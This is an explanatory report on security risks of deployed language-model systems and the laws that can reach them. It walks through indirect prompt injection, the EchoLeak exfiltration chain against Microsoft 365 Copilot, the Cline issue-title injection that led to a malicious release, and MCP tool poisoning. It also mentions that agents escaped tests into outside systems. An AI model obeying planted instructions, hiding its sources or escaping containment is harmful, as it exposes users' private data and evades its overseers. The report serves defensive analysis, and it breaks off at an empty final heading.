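# Security risks of AI systems after release, and which laws and policies can reach them

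## How a safe-looking model becomes an insecure system

Large language models are programs that take in text and produce more text. A company trains one on a very large body of writing, tests it and offers it to others, who build it into chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and programs that handle email. The resulting system includes the model, its standing instructions, the data it can read, the accounts it can act through and the machines it runs on. Most of these other parts are put together after the company has finished training and testing the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but do considerable harm in a system that can write to a database.

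Laws on AI security differ in how much of such a system they can regulate. Judging these laws requires knowing who controls each part.

### Who controls what

The *developer* is the organisation that trains the model. It chooses the training data, shapes the model's behaviour in later rounds of training, runs tests and decides when the model is ready. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights (or parameters). The developer can keep that file private and answer requests over the internet, or publish it as an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and alter. After publication, the developer has very little control over what happens to the model.

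The *integrator* builds the model into a product, writes the standing instructions, connects data sources and sets permissions. The integrator also supplies *tools*, which are pieces of software the model can call on, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model only writes text. A program around it reads that text, picks out a request ("send this message to this address") and carries it out. An *agent* is an AI system that works through a task in several such steps, with the result of each going back into the model before the next.

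*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) says a model can run on the user's own device, on the company's premises, with a cloud provider or on some mixture of these. It adds that customers of an outside host usually share one model, and that this sharing can leak data between them if the host takes no precautions. A company that runs a model on its own machines and answers customers' requests is an *inference provider*.

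The *deployer* uses the finished system in its own work and decides which staff can use it, which mailboxes it can access and whether anyone reads the logs. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

Sources use different labels. On 1 May 2026 the US cyber security agency CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint advice on agents from six agencies in five countries. Its design advice is for "agentic AI developers", meaning whoever builds the agent, who would mostly be called integrators here. Its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators.

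### One model, one mailbox

Suppose a firm starts with a plain chatbot. The user types, the model answers, and nobody else controls what the model receives. A hostile user can try *jailbreaking*, which means talking the model into writing something the developer's rules forbid. The user is the attacker, and a successful attack produces text on the user's own screen.

Now the integrator connects the same model, with the same weights, to the user's mailbox so that it can summarise the morning's email. Anyone who knows the address can send text that the model will read. A sender can therefore attempt *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, so that the system follows them. Here the user is the victim. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection",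 complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking. He worries that product builders who make this mistake will dismiss prompt injection as the model company's embarrassment and do nothing.

The attack works because a language model doesn't separate instructions from the other text it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who signs himself David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can defeat that attack by keeping commands and data apart, so that the database never runs the data as commands. A language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email together, as one run of tokens (words and pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. David C thinks a complete fix may never come.

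Finally, the integrator lets the assistant send and delete mail, because users want it to reply to emails. In Willison's example, an attacker then sends a friendly note asking the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to the attacker and delete the originals. The attacker can use those emails to take over the owner's other accounts.

The weights are identical in every row below.

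| What the model can reach | Who can put text in front of it | What a successful attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a chatbot) | The user | Forbidden text, on the attacker's own screen |
| One mailbox, reading only | The user and anyone who sends mail | A false summary, and private mail as well if the answer can carry a link or load an image |
| One mailbox, reading, sending and deleting | The same people | Stolen mail, deleted evidence, and messages to colleagues in the owner's name |
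| Every mailbox in the firm | Anyone who writes to anyone there | All of that, for the whole staff |

Willison warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The last is easy to overlook because an assistant that cannot send email may still display a link or load an image, and the web address of either can carry stolen text to whoever runs the site. He listed Microsoft 365 Copilot, where researchers found the EchoLeak flaw, among the products that had recently been vulnerable to this kind of theft.

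In computer security, a program in the assistant's position has long been called a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with less authority steers into misusing its own. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the permission.

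The mailbox assistant has much the same problem as Hardy's deputy. Hardy could repair his deputy by making it use a separate permission for each file, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can only limit the damage.

The usual way to do that is *least privilege*, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors cite an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot send mail from the owner's account, so an assistant should not be able to either while it reads the stranger's message. This would fix the vulnerability in this example but also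 remove much of what people want the assistant for. The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, a description that fits few firms' email.

Researchers measure how well these attacks work by their *attack success rate*, the share of either attempts or attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose an attacker tries ten different emails against each of 20 tasks, and on ten of those tasks exactly one email works. The attacker succeeds in 5% of attempts but on 50% of tasks. Similarly, Willison distrusts filters said to catch 95% of attacks because an attacker can always reword the message and send it again.

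A test before release would have caught some of this. *Pre-release review* means testing or reporting, required or invited, before a developer makes a model available to others. A reviewer can connect the model to a mock mailbox and count how often it follows planted instructions, and the six agencies recommend evaluating agents with different tools and degrees of autonomy. But the reviewer cannot test a permission that an integrator will grant next year. In one scenario the agencies describe, a firm checks a purchasing agent's access once, at launch, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent did have permission.

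### What training settles and what it leaves open

Some risks start with the developer. An attacker who gets text into the training data can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger appears. Slides by Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put the share of data needed to cause failures at about 0.001%. That would still be ten thousand documents in a set of a billion, but much training data comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, judge that controls added at deployment can rarely repair such damage on their own.

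Theft of the weights is also mainly the developer's problem. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and no later change to a product can undo the theft. The risk begins when training produces the weights and lasts as long as anyone stores a copy.

A *deployment-time risk* arises once a system is in use. An *architectural risk* comes from how a model is connected to data, tools, memory and other systems. The mailbox assistant has both. An inference provider that shows one customer's prompts to another creates a deployment-time risk even though no tool is involved. The word "poisoning" can obscure the distinction because, as Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out, it covers tampering both with training data and with the documents, stored memories or tool descriptions that a finished system reads. A developer can screen the training data but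 not a customer's document store.

An unreleased model that its developer uses internally is harder to classify as in development or in operation. Suppose the engineers let a new model write code and run experiments, with access to the company's repositories and passwords. To outsiders, it is still under development. Moia and colleagues draw the line between development and operation at deployment, and by that test the model is already in operation, because it has tools, permissions and people relying on it. It can become a confused deputy like any other deployed model, with the developer as integrator, host and deployer. Its risks therefore count as deployment-time risks, but a review held only at release would come too late for them. This is already a practical concern, because in 2026 AI companies' own agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems.

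### A lifecycle in 32 stages

Batzolis and colleagues published their lifecycle model in August 2026 to match rules to the stages where they apply. It has 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the AI model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. A new stage generally begins where there is a material change in who could attack, what they could reach or how they would get access. For instance, training on example answers and training on people's preferences are separate stages because different people could corrupt them. The permission to send mail falls under "agency and permission control", a stage in the application layer.

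The paper then examines three sets of rules: NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, the EU's AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, a certifiable international management standard. It sorts each provision by the stage whose activities it covers and by whether it is decision-shaping or evidence-producing. Decision-shaping provisions bear on choices such as which data to use, while evidence-producing provisions call for documents, logs or reports. Of the 33 provisions counted, 11 fell in the data and model layers, and ten of those were decision-shaping. The other 22 fell from the boundary between model and distribution onwards, and all were evidence-producing. The paper concludes that regulators see most at the deployment end, while developers make the most consequential decisions early and largely out of view.

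This result is very clean, partly because of the paper's definitions. Its examples of decision-shaping matters are data selection, alignment strategy and capability boundaries, which are all part of development, so a rule about a running system is unlikely to be classed as decision-shaping. The paper counts human oversight as evidence-producing, yet a rule that a person must approve each outgoing email would plainly shape what the assistant does. The count also doesn't quite match the text, which describes the AI Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models as evidence-producing. The paper's table puts two of those duties (a summary of training data, and adversarial testing) in the early layers, where the count allows only one.

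The paper calls the mapping interpretive and accepts that other analysts might move some provisions to neighbouring stages, but says the main pattern should hold. It may, but the paper describes no independent check of the labels, and 33 judgements by the people who designed the scheme are weak evidence for a claim about the whole regulatory landscape.

The count also does not measure which decisions matter most. In the mailbox example, the data and model layers stay the same while the damage grows from forbidden text to stolen accounts. The figures may be more informative about the later stages of the lifecycle. If all 22 later provisions only produce evidence, none of them makes an integrator withhold the permission to send.

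The paper is more persuasive where it follows responsibility from one party to the next. When a data team hands its records to the people training the model, no outside body verifies that the records are complete. When a deployer receives a system, it becomes accountable for human oversight, logging and telling users that they are dealing with AI, typically without having seen the earlier choices that these duties depend on. The scheme passes responsibility directly from provider to deployer, with no separate handoff for the integrator who connected the mailbox.

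### Four questions for every lever

A *governance lever* is a legal or policy tool that can change what a developer, integrator, deployer or host does. Four things determine whether a lever can reach a system like the mailbox assistant.

1. **Whom does it bind?** A duty on developers leaves an integrator free to grant whatever permissions it likes, unless the developer passes the duty on by contract.
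2. **What triggers it?** It could be the size of a training run, a release, a sale or an incident. A release trigger misses internal use beforehand and permissions added afterwards.
3. **What can it require?** A duty to keep logs leaves the permission to send in place. An order to remove the permission, or to withdraw the product, does not.
4. **Who checks?** A regulator might, or an auditor, a large customer, a court after the damage, or nobody.

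The six agencies' advice is about right for the mailbox assistant. It recommends least privilege, human approval of important steps, and a separate identity for each agent. But the advice is not binding, it helps only if an organisation chooses to consult it, and nobody checks later whether the assistant can still write to every inbox.

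## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It resembles the mailbox assistant but can read far more. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that an outsider could get confidential data from a firm that used Copilot by emailing one of its employees, who did not have to click on anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

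*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later academic case study, uses only public material and does not reproduce the attack, so it helps explain the chain of events but does not independently confirm it. Microsoft repaired the flaw and rated it as critical, which is better confirmation.

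### From a stranger's email to the model's input

Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. When an employee asks a question, software searches the firm's material for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model receives. Ravia says the search covered the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chat history. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote the answer. OpenAI was therefore the developer, Microsoft the integrator and the customer the deployer.

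An outsider could not ask Copilot questions but could email the mailbox it searched. The attacker still had to make the email turn up in a search. Ravia's team assumed that Copilot used a common type of search engine, which converts each passage into a list of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email about one subject would turn up only when someone asked about that subject, so the team wrote a long email with sections on many everyday office topics. They expected the software to split it into passages that would match many questions. Ravia reports that Copilot did retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

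The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link, but the employee did have to ask Copilot something. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background. In the other two accounts, the email reaches the model only when a question leads Copilot to retrieve it, though the difference is small for anyone who uses Copilot every day.

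### How the data got out

Microsoft used a classifier to catch emails with hidden instructions before they reached the model. Ravia's team got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning AI. Ravia considers this kind of attack inherently hard to detect because such an email looks like an ordinary request to a colleague.

The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the text it had been given and write it into a web address. Copilot was supposed to delete links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and missed a less common one. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the team replaced it with an image, which a browser fetches automatically.

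Another safeguard, the page's content security policy, blocked this. The policy lists the sites from which a browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were. The team first found a route through SharePoint that worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. The team then found a Teams service that would fetch material from any address it received. The browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

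Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but the email contained an instruction not to mention it, which the model followed. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

The attack could reach anything in the model's input at that moment, including earlier messages in the conversation and any documents the search had fetched. It could not copy the firm's whole archive at once.

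### The model's part and the product's part

| Step | Safeguard that failed or was missing | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|
| The email gets past screening | Classifier for injected instructions | Product |
| The email enters the same input as confidential files | None between outside and internal sources | Product |
| The model follows the email's instructions | The model's ability to tell whose instructions count | Model |
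| The answer contains an outside address | Link filter | Product |
| The browser sends the data without a click | List of permitted sites, which included a service that forwards requests | Product |
| The answer leaves out the email | Source references | Both, because the product let the model's output decide what to show |

If GPT-4 had ignored the instructions in the email, no data would have leaked, despite the gaps in the link filter and the list of allowed sites. A pre-release review of GPT-4 alone could not have found those gaps, because they were in Microsoft's software. The review might have shown that GPT-4 follows instructions in documents, but any integrator could already have known that in 2025.

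Customers could do very little to protect themselves. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, points out that customers can label sensitive files and restrict Copilot's use of them. That would have limited what the attack could steal, but only for labelled files.

Willison (2025) called EchoLeak another case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three because of product decisions. An integrator can break the attack by removing any one of them. An office assistant is pointless without private data, so the practical choice is to remove one of the other two.

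Reddy and Gujral favour restricting the untrusted content. They argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. The employee could still ask for outside mail explicitly, but without that request, an answer about a project might miss an important email from a new client. Blocking the routes by which data can leave takes less away from the user, often just an image or a link, but the integrator has to find every route. Microsoft had tried to do this and had missed one in its own Teams service.

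### Severity, repair and victims

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the catalogue entry, shows two scores on the standard ten-point severity scale. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was easy to carry out over a network, required no account or user action, and could expose a lot of confidential data. Only Microsoft recorded a minor effect on the integrity of data and a change of "scope", meaning that a flaw in one component harms another. They may disagree about scope because they differ on whether a firm's files are part of Copilot or belong to separate systems that Copilot can reach.

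Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May, and Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Gruss thought this was a very long wait for a flaw of this kind, and attributed it partly to the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new type of vulnerability to them.

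Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, the company could repair it for everyone at once. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the advisory, in which Microsoft said that it had fully mitigated the flaw, that users did not need to do anything and that it was publishing the entry for transparency. The advisory does not explain the repair. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing the less common links and embedded images from incoming external content, and added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. They cite no source for either change. If they are right, the repair changed what reached the model and what could leave, but not the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email.

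Their paper also has a table of which defences would stop which steps of the attack. According to the table, a strict list of permitted sites would stop the zero-click leak, as would asking a person to approve the use of external content, but labelling outside text for the model would not. The paper calls the table theoretical in one place and refers to "our tests" in another, but it also says that the researchers ran no experiments, so the table is best read as informed reasoning about the attack.

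There are no known victims. Microsoft told Goldman that it fixed the flaw before any customer was affected, and its advisory lists the flaw as not exploited. CISA recorded no exploitation three days after disclosure, and that entry was still in place in November 2026. Microsoft is well placed to know, since the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. But it was speaking about its own product, and customers would have struggled to check its claim because employees would have seen so little of an attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which can only mean that researchers demonstrated it on a product in commercial use.

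The claim that EchoLeak was first also needs qualifying. Willison described it as an extended variant of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to a malicious source or let the attacker steal only very limited data.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Reddy and Gujral trace indirect prompt injection to a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, *Not what you've signed up for*, which Microsoft also cites for the idea. The paper showed that hidden text on a web page could make a chatbot override its system's rules. EchoLeak used the same technique against a product with access to a firm's private files.

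Many security researchers think such attacks will keep working because of a structural weakness also found in the mailbox assistant: the model receives instructions and data in one stream. Gruss told Goldman that the basic design flaw was using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre illustrates the problem with a recruitment tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may treat this as an instruction. Programmers can properly defend a database against the equivalent attack with a *parameterised query*, which fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the user's text. The database never runs text in that slot as a command, but a language model has no such slot.

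Developers can train models to resist planted instructions by showing them many documents that contain such instructions and rewarding them for carrying on with the user's task. Integrators can also mark outside text. Microsoft's method, Spotlighting, puts random markers around a document, inserts a special character between its words or encodes the whole text, and tells the model never to obey anything marked in this way. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, but argues that models don't inherently distinguish instructions from data, so an attacker may always find a wording that gets through.

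That objection is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that training must fail. People also receive instructions and other information through the same eyes and ears, and most office workers can read a stranger's email without following every instruction in it. A model might learn to do this well enough for many purposes. Gruss pointed to research on models that better separate instructions from data.

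An email assistant is a particularly hard case, though, because it can't ignore every instruction in an email. Its user may ask it to do what a colleague's message requests, so it has to judge which requests the user would want it to carry out. EchoLeak's instructions looked like a routine work request, which makes this judgement difficult. And because an attacker can keep trying, even a model that resists 99 attempts in 100 might not be safe to connect to a firm's confidential files.

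Companies that build these systems do not seem to rely on training alone. A brief on agent security from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers models, their guardrails, the tools they call and the software that runs them. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models and says it designs its systems so that a successful injection need not harm the customer. It distinguishes *probabilistic* defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from *deterministic* ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Training and classifiers are probabilistic, while a rule that blocks images from outside sites is deterministic.

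EchoLeak shows the limits of that guarantee. The link filter and the list of permitted sites were closer to fixed rules than to guesses, yet both failed, because a deterministic defence covers only the routes its designers thought of. Still, the designers could close the gaps in those rules once they knew about them, which is much easier than correcting a model's response to every possible email.

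### Since EchoLeak

Similar flaws have continued to appear. In October 2025, *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and *CVE-2025-59286* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cyber security institute, recorded command-injection flaws in Copilot for Word and Copilot Chat, both with a score of 9.3. The entries do not indicate whether an email could have triggered either flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a closer match, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the same one-sentence description as EchoLeak. It scored 7.1, partly because the attack needed some action by the user, and Microsoft recorded no exploitation.

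Other companies' products have had the same problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account and the web. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent ran, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own devices. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a 2026 demonstration against Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Willison had admired how Claude's web-fetching tool was designed to prevent such leaks, but Ayush Paul found a flaw in the design.

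*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported four attacks on agents by four research teams within about ten days in July 2026 and attributed all of them to the same flaw, but at least one had a different cause. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because Claude for Chrome did not check that clicks were real. This was an ordinary programming error, and a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not have fixed it. The attack still resembles EchoLeak in that the attacker had little access and used the assistant's.

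All of these are demonstrations or recorded flaws, not known thefts. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Proofpoint, a security company, has seen people on closed criminal forums develop, refine and advertise tools for indirect prompt injection. Some sellers charge by subscription. Proofpoint sells protection against such threats, and criminals may exaggerate how well their tools work. The advertisements are evidence of a market, but they don't show that any buyer has stolen data.

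The market still matters because a working tool would let a much less skilled buyer skip most of the effort that went into finding EchoLeak. Gruss's team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. The history of SQL injection also suggests that a lack of known early victims is not very reassuring. David C notes that researchers first described it in the 1990s but that attacks peaked only around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases and few had protected them.

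## The Cline compromise and the software supply chain of agents

Cline is an open-source coding agent that can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. On 17 February 2026, an outsider published a new version of its command-line program under Cline's name. Installing that version also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent that users had not asked for. The outsider probably got publishing access through a bug report whose title contained instructions for an AI model. Unlike EchoLeak, which has no known victims, this attack changed real users' machines, though it seems to have done them little harm.

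*Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, 2026) describes the weakness, which Khan had found and reported weeks earlier. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the project's own account, agrees on how the weakness worked.

### From a bug report to a release

Cline keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an *issue*, a public bug report or request. GitHub also runs automated jobs called *workflows*, which can test code or publish a release. On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow that passed each new issue to Anthropic's model Claude to sort and write a first reply. The workflow used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's tool for running Claude inside GitHub. Anthropic was therefore the developer, and Cline was both integrator and deployer.

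This workflow could read Cline's code but not change it, and it held no publishing credentials. It was still connected to the publishing system, through files that GitHub let different workflows share. Each link in the chain trusted the one before it:

1. Public text. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's instructions, so any GitHub user could attempt an indirect prompt injection. Anthropic's tool normally runs only for people who have permission to change a project's code, but Cline had switched that restriction off so that Claude could answer the public.
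2. AI workflow. Claude could run any command on the temporary machine that GitHub provided. When Khan tried the attack on a copy of the project, Claude ran his code every time. Least privilege would have broken the chain most cheaply here. Sorting issues takes permission to read and label them, and without a command line a successful injection might have produced only a wrong label or a misleading reply.
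3. Build system. Workflows on the project's main branch shared a *cache*, a store of files that saves them from repeating work. An attacker's code in the issue workflow could replace those files, and the job that published a test version each night would then load them. Least privilege would have kept the release job away from any files that the issue workflow could alter.
4. Publishing credential. The nightly job held tokens, which work like passwords for publishing software. The tokens for test versions could also publish ordinary releases, because the registries granted access by publisher or by package. With a separate package and account for test versions, a thief could have reached only the people who had chosen to install those.
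5. Users' machines. The package could run a command of its own during installation, with the user's permissions. A user who blocked such commands would not have received OpenClaw.

After the disclosure, Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve its production releases. That rule protected the normal release process, but someone with a stolen token could publish without that approval.

### The eight hours on 17 February

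Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried three more times to reach Cline, then published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. He passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all of them.

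Rizwan explains that staff had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. When they checked npm's management page, it showed no active tokens, but the exposed token still worked. Someone used it at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February to publish version 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later.

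The usual figure of about 4,000 downloads has a single source, the security company StepSecurity. Likhith (2026) gives it in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, written for the company, and The Hacker News (2026) attributes it to StepSecurity too. The figure is plausible, because *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports 418,545 downloads over the 30 days to 17 February, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours. The number of affected people is harder to estimate because automated systems may download the same package many times.

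Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added command that installed OpenClaw. Likhith warns that OpenClaw's background service would give an attacker lasting access, but Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, says this release neither installed nor started the service and compares the attack to a prank. Plate's reading fits the added command better. Likhith also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the command fetched the latest version in mid-February, which the flaw no longer affected.

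OpenClaw is an agent designed to have broad access to its owner's computer, so Rizwan goes too far in writing that it poses no security risk. The attacker could also have used the same command to install a program that steals passwords.

### How closely the attack followed Khan's report

The best evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an investigation carried out with an AI tool. Bargury recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account had opened it on Cline's project on 28 January (UTC), 12 days before Khan went public. The issue's title closely followed wording from Khan's tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that he had run those tests in a publicly visible copy of the project, and the attacker probably found them there.

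Khan found that Cline's nightly release job failed in unusual ways between 31 January and 3 February. Cache tampering can cause such failures, but this evidence is circumstantial. He could not tell whether the attacker had got in through the issue workflow, though he thought it the most obvious route. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief took the token.

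Bargury dates the theft of the credentials to the minute the issue was opened, which is more precise than the evidence supports. In the sequence Khan describes, the credentials would have leaked only later, when a release job loaded the altered files. The attacker's code is also gone because someone deleted the files that held it. Still, the issue, the failures, the anonymous email and the stolen token fit together well, and no published account offers a different explanation. Bargury thinks the culprit was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had tested another company's project the day before. This is a guess about motive, though it would explain the mild payload.

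### The Model Context Protocol and what an agent trusts

The Cline attacker needed a stolen token to get software onto other people's machines. It is easier to offer people a connector for their agent that they install themselves.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a common way to connect models to tools. A connector, called an MCP server, offers one or more tools, such as "send an email" or "search this database". Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs it needs. The user's AI application adds the descriptions to the model's input and passes the model's requests to the connector.

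According to *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the model treats a tool's description as trusted context. Whoever writes the description can therefore hide instructions in it, an attack known as *tool poisoning*. The connector is also an ordinary program that often runs with the user's credentials and access to their files. And it can change after the user approves it, so trusting it also means trusting its future updates.

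An update made one connector, postmark-mcp, malicious. It copied the name and code of a real connector for Postmark, an email delivery service. Koi Security, which discovered the attack, found that 15 versions had worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* put the connector's downloads at 1,500 a week.

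Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the 15 clean versions were all released within two days.

The connector added the hidden recipient after the model submitted an email, so the attack could work without prompt injection, even when the model had written exactly what its user wanted. Testing the model before its release could not have revealed the attack. Least privilege would not have helped much either, because an email connector needs permission to send email. Users would have been safer if they had stayed on a version they had checked, or had allowed mail only to approved recipients.

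Updates of this kind are hard to police because connectors change so often. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 connectors in the official public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most had rewritten their descriptions, and many of the rewrites were probably harmless, but 370 connectors had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine, but points out that neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it cannot show when the text that a model reads has changed.

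Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 connectors and found no overt tool poisoning. That suggests overt poisoning is rare, though the scanner looks for known patterns and could have missed disguised instructions. The scan doesn't show whether attacks like postmark-mcp are rare, because none of its eight categories covers a connector that sends its developer a copy of the user's mail.

Plug-ins and editor extensions create similar risks. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026) reports that in October, the maker of the popular AI code editor Cursor removed a malicious extension that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent.

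### What is new, and what older practice would have prevented

In an ordinary package compromise, an attacker takes over a maintainer's account or slips harmful code into a project, and the registry delivers that code to everyone who updates. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes an example from September 2026, when someone published malicious versions of a memory plug-in for OpenClaw, apparently from a compromised account. The malware stole passwords and keys. Most of this would have been familiar ten years ago, but the agent made it worse, because the malware ran again whenever the agent recalled a memory to answer a prompt, and the plug-in exposed those prompts to the attacker.

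The new part of the Cline attack was the entry method. Khan notes that reaching a project's build system used to require contributing code, compromising a maintainer or exploiting a more conventional workflow flaw. Here the attacker needed only a GitHub account and a persuasive sentence. Rizwan rightly concludes that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

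Established practice would have stopped most of what followed. Cline already used *trusted publishing*, in which the registry accepts a release from an approved workflow that uses a short-lived credential. Plate infers from the package's records that Cline had also left on the older method, which uses long-lived tokens. npm's documentation strongly recommends restricting that method. If Cline had restricted it, the token would have been useless on 17 February, because the vulnerable workflow was gone by then. The restriction might not have been enough in January, when an attacker inside the release job could perhaps have published from there.

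Users could also have noticed that version 2.3.0 lacked the signed record of where it was built, which earlier releases carried. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release within 14 minutes, partly because this record was missing. Likhith also recommends waiting before installing new versions, and StepSecurity's product waits two days by default. StepSecurity profits from this advice, but it is sound because the bad release was current for only eight hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided it. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

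Other projects have also exposed AI workflows to the public. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, analysed 13,392 workflows that used AI tools and judged 496 (3.7%) exploitable. One belonged to OpenAI's coding agent, and an official example from Google had the same weakness. The researchers reviewed the cases by hand but did not attack the live projects. Many cases would do less damage than Cline's, for instance by letting an outsider influence how a project labels its issues.

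The same study found that only 21 of the 1,033 tools in its sample let a project control who could trigger them. The share is still below 3% after excluding the 301 tools that turned out not to use a language model. Protection built into the tool matters because workflow authors seldom add their own. Wang and colleagues found that the tool provided effective protection in 335 of the 881 workflows where outsiders' text could reach something sensitive, while the workflow's author did so in only 56.

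### Who could have acted

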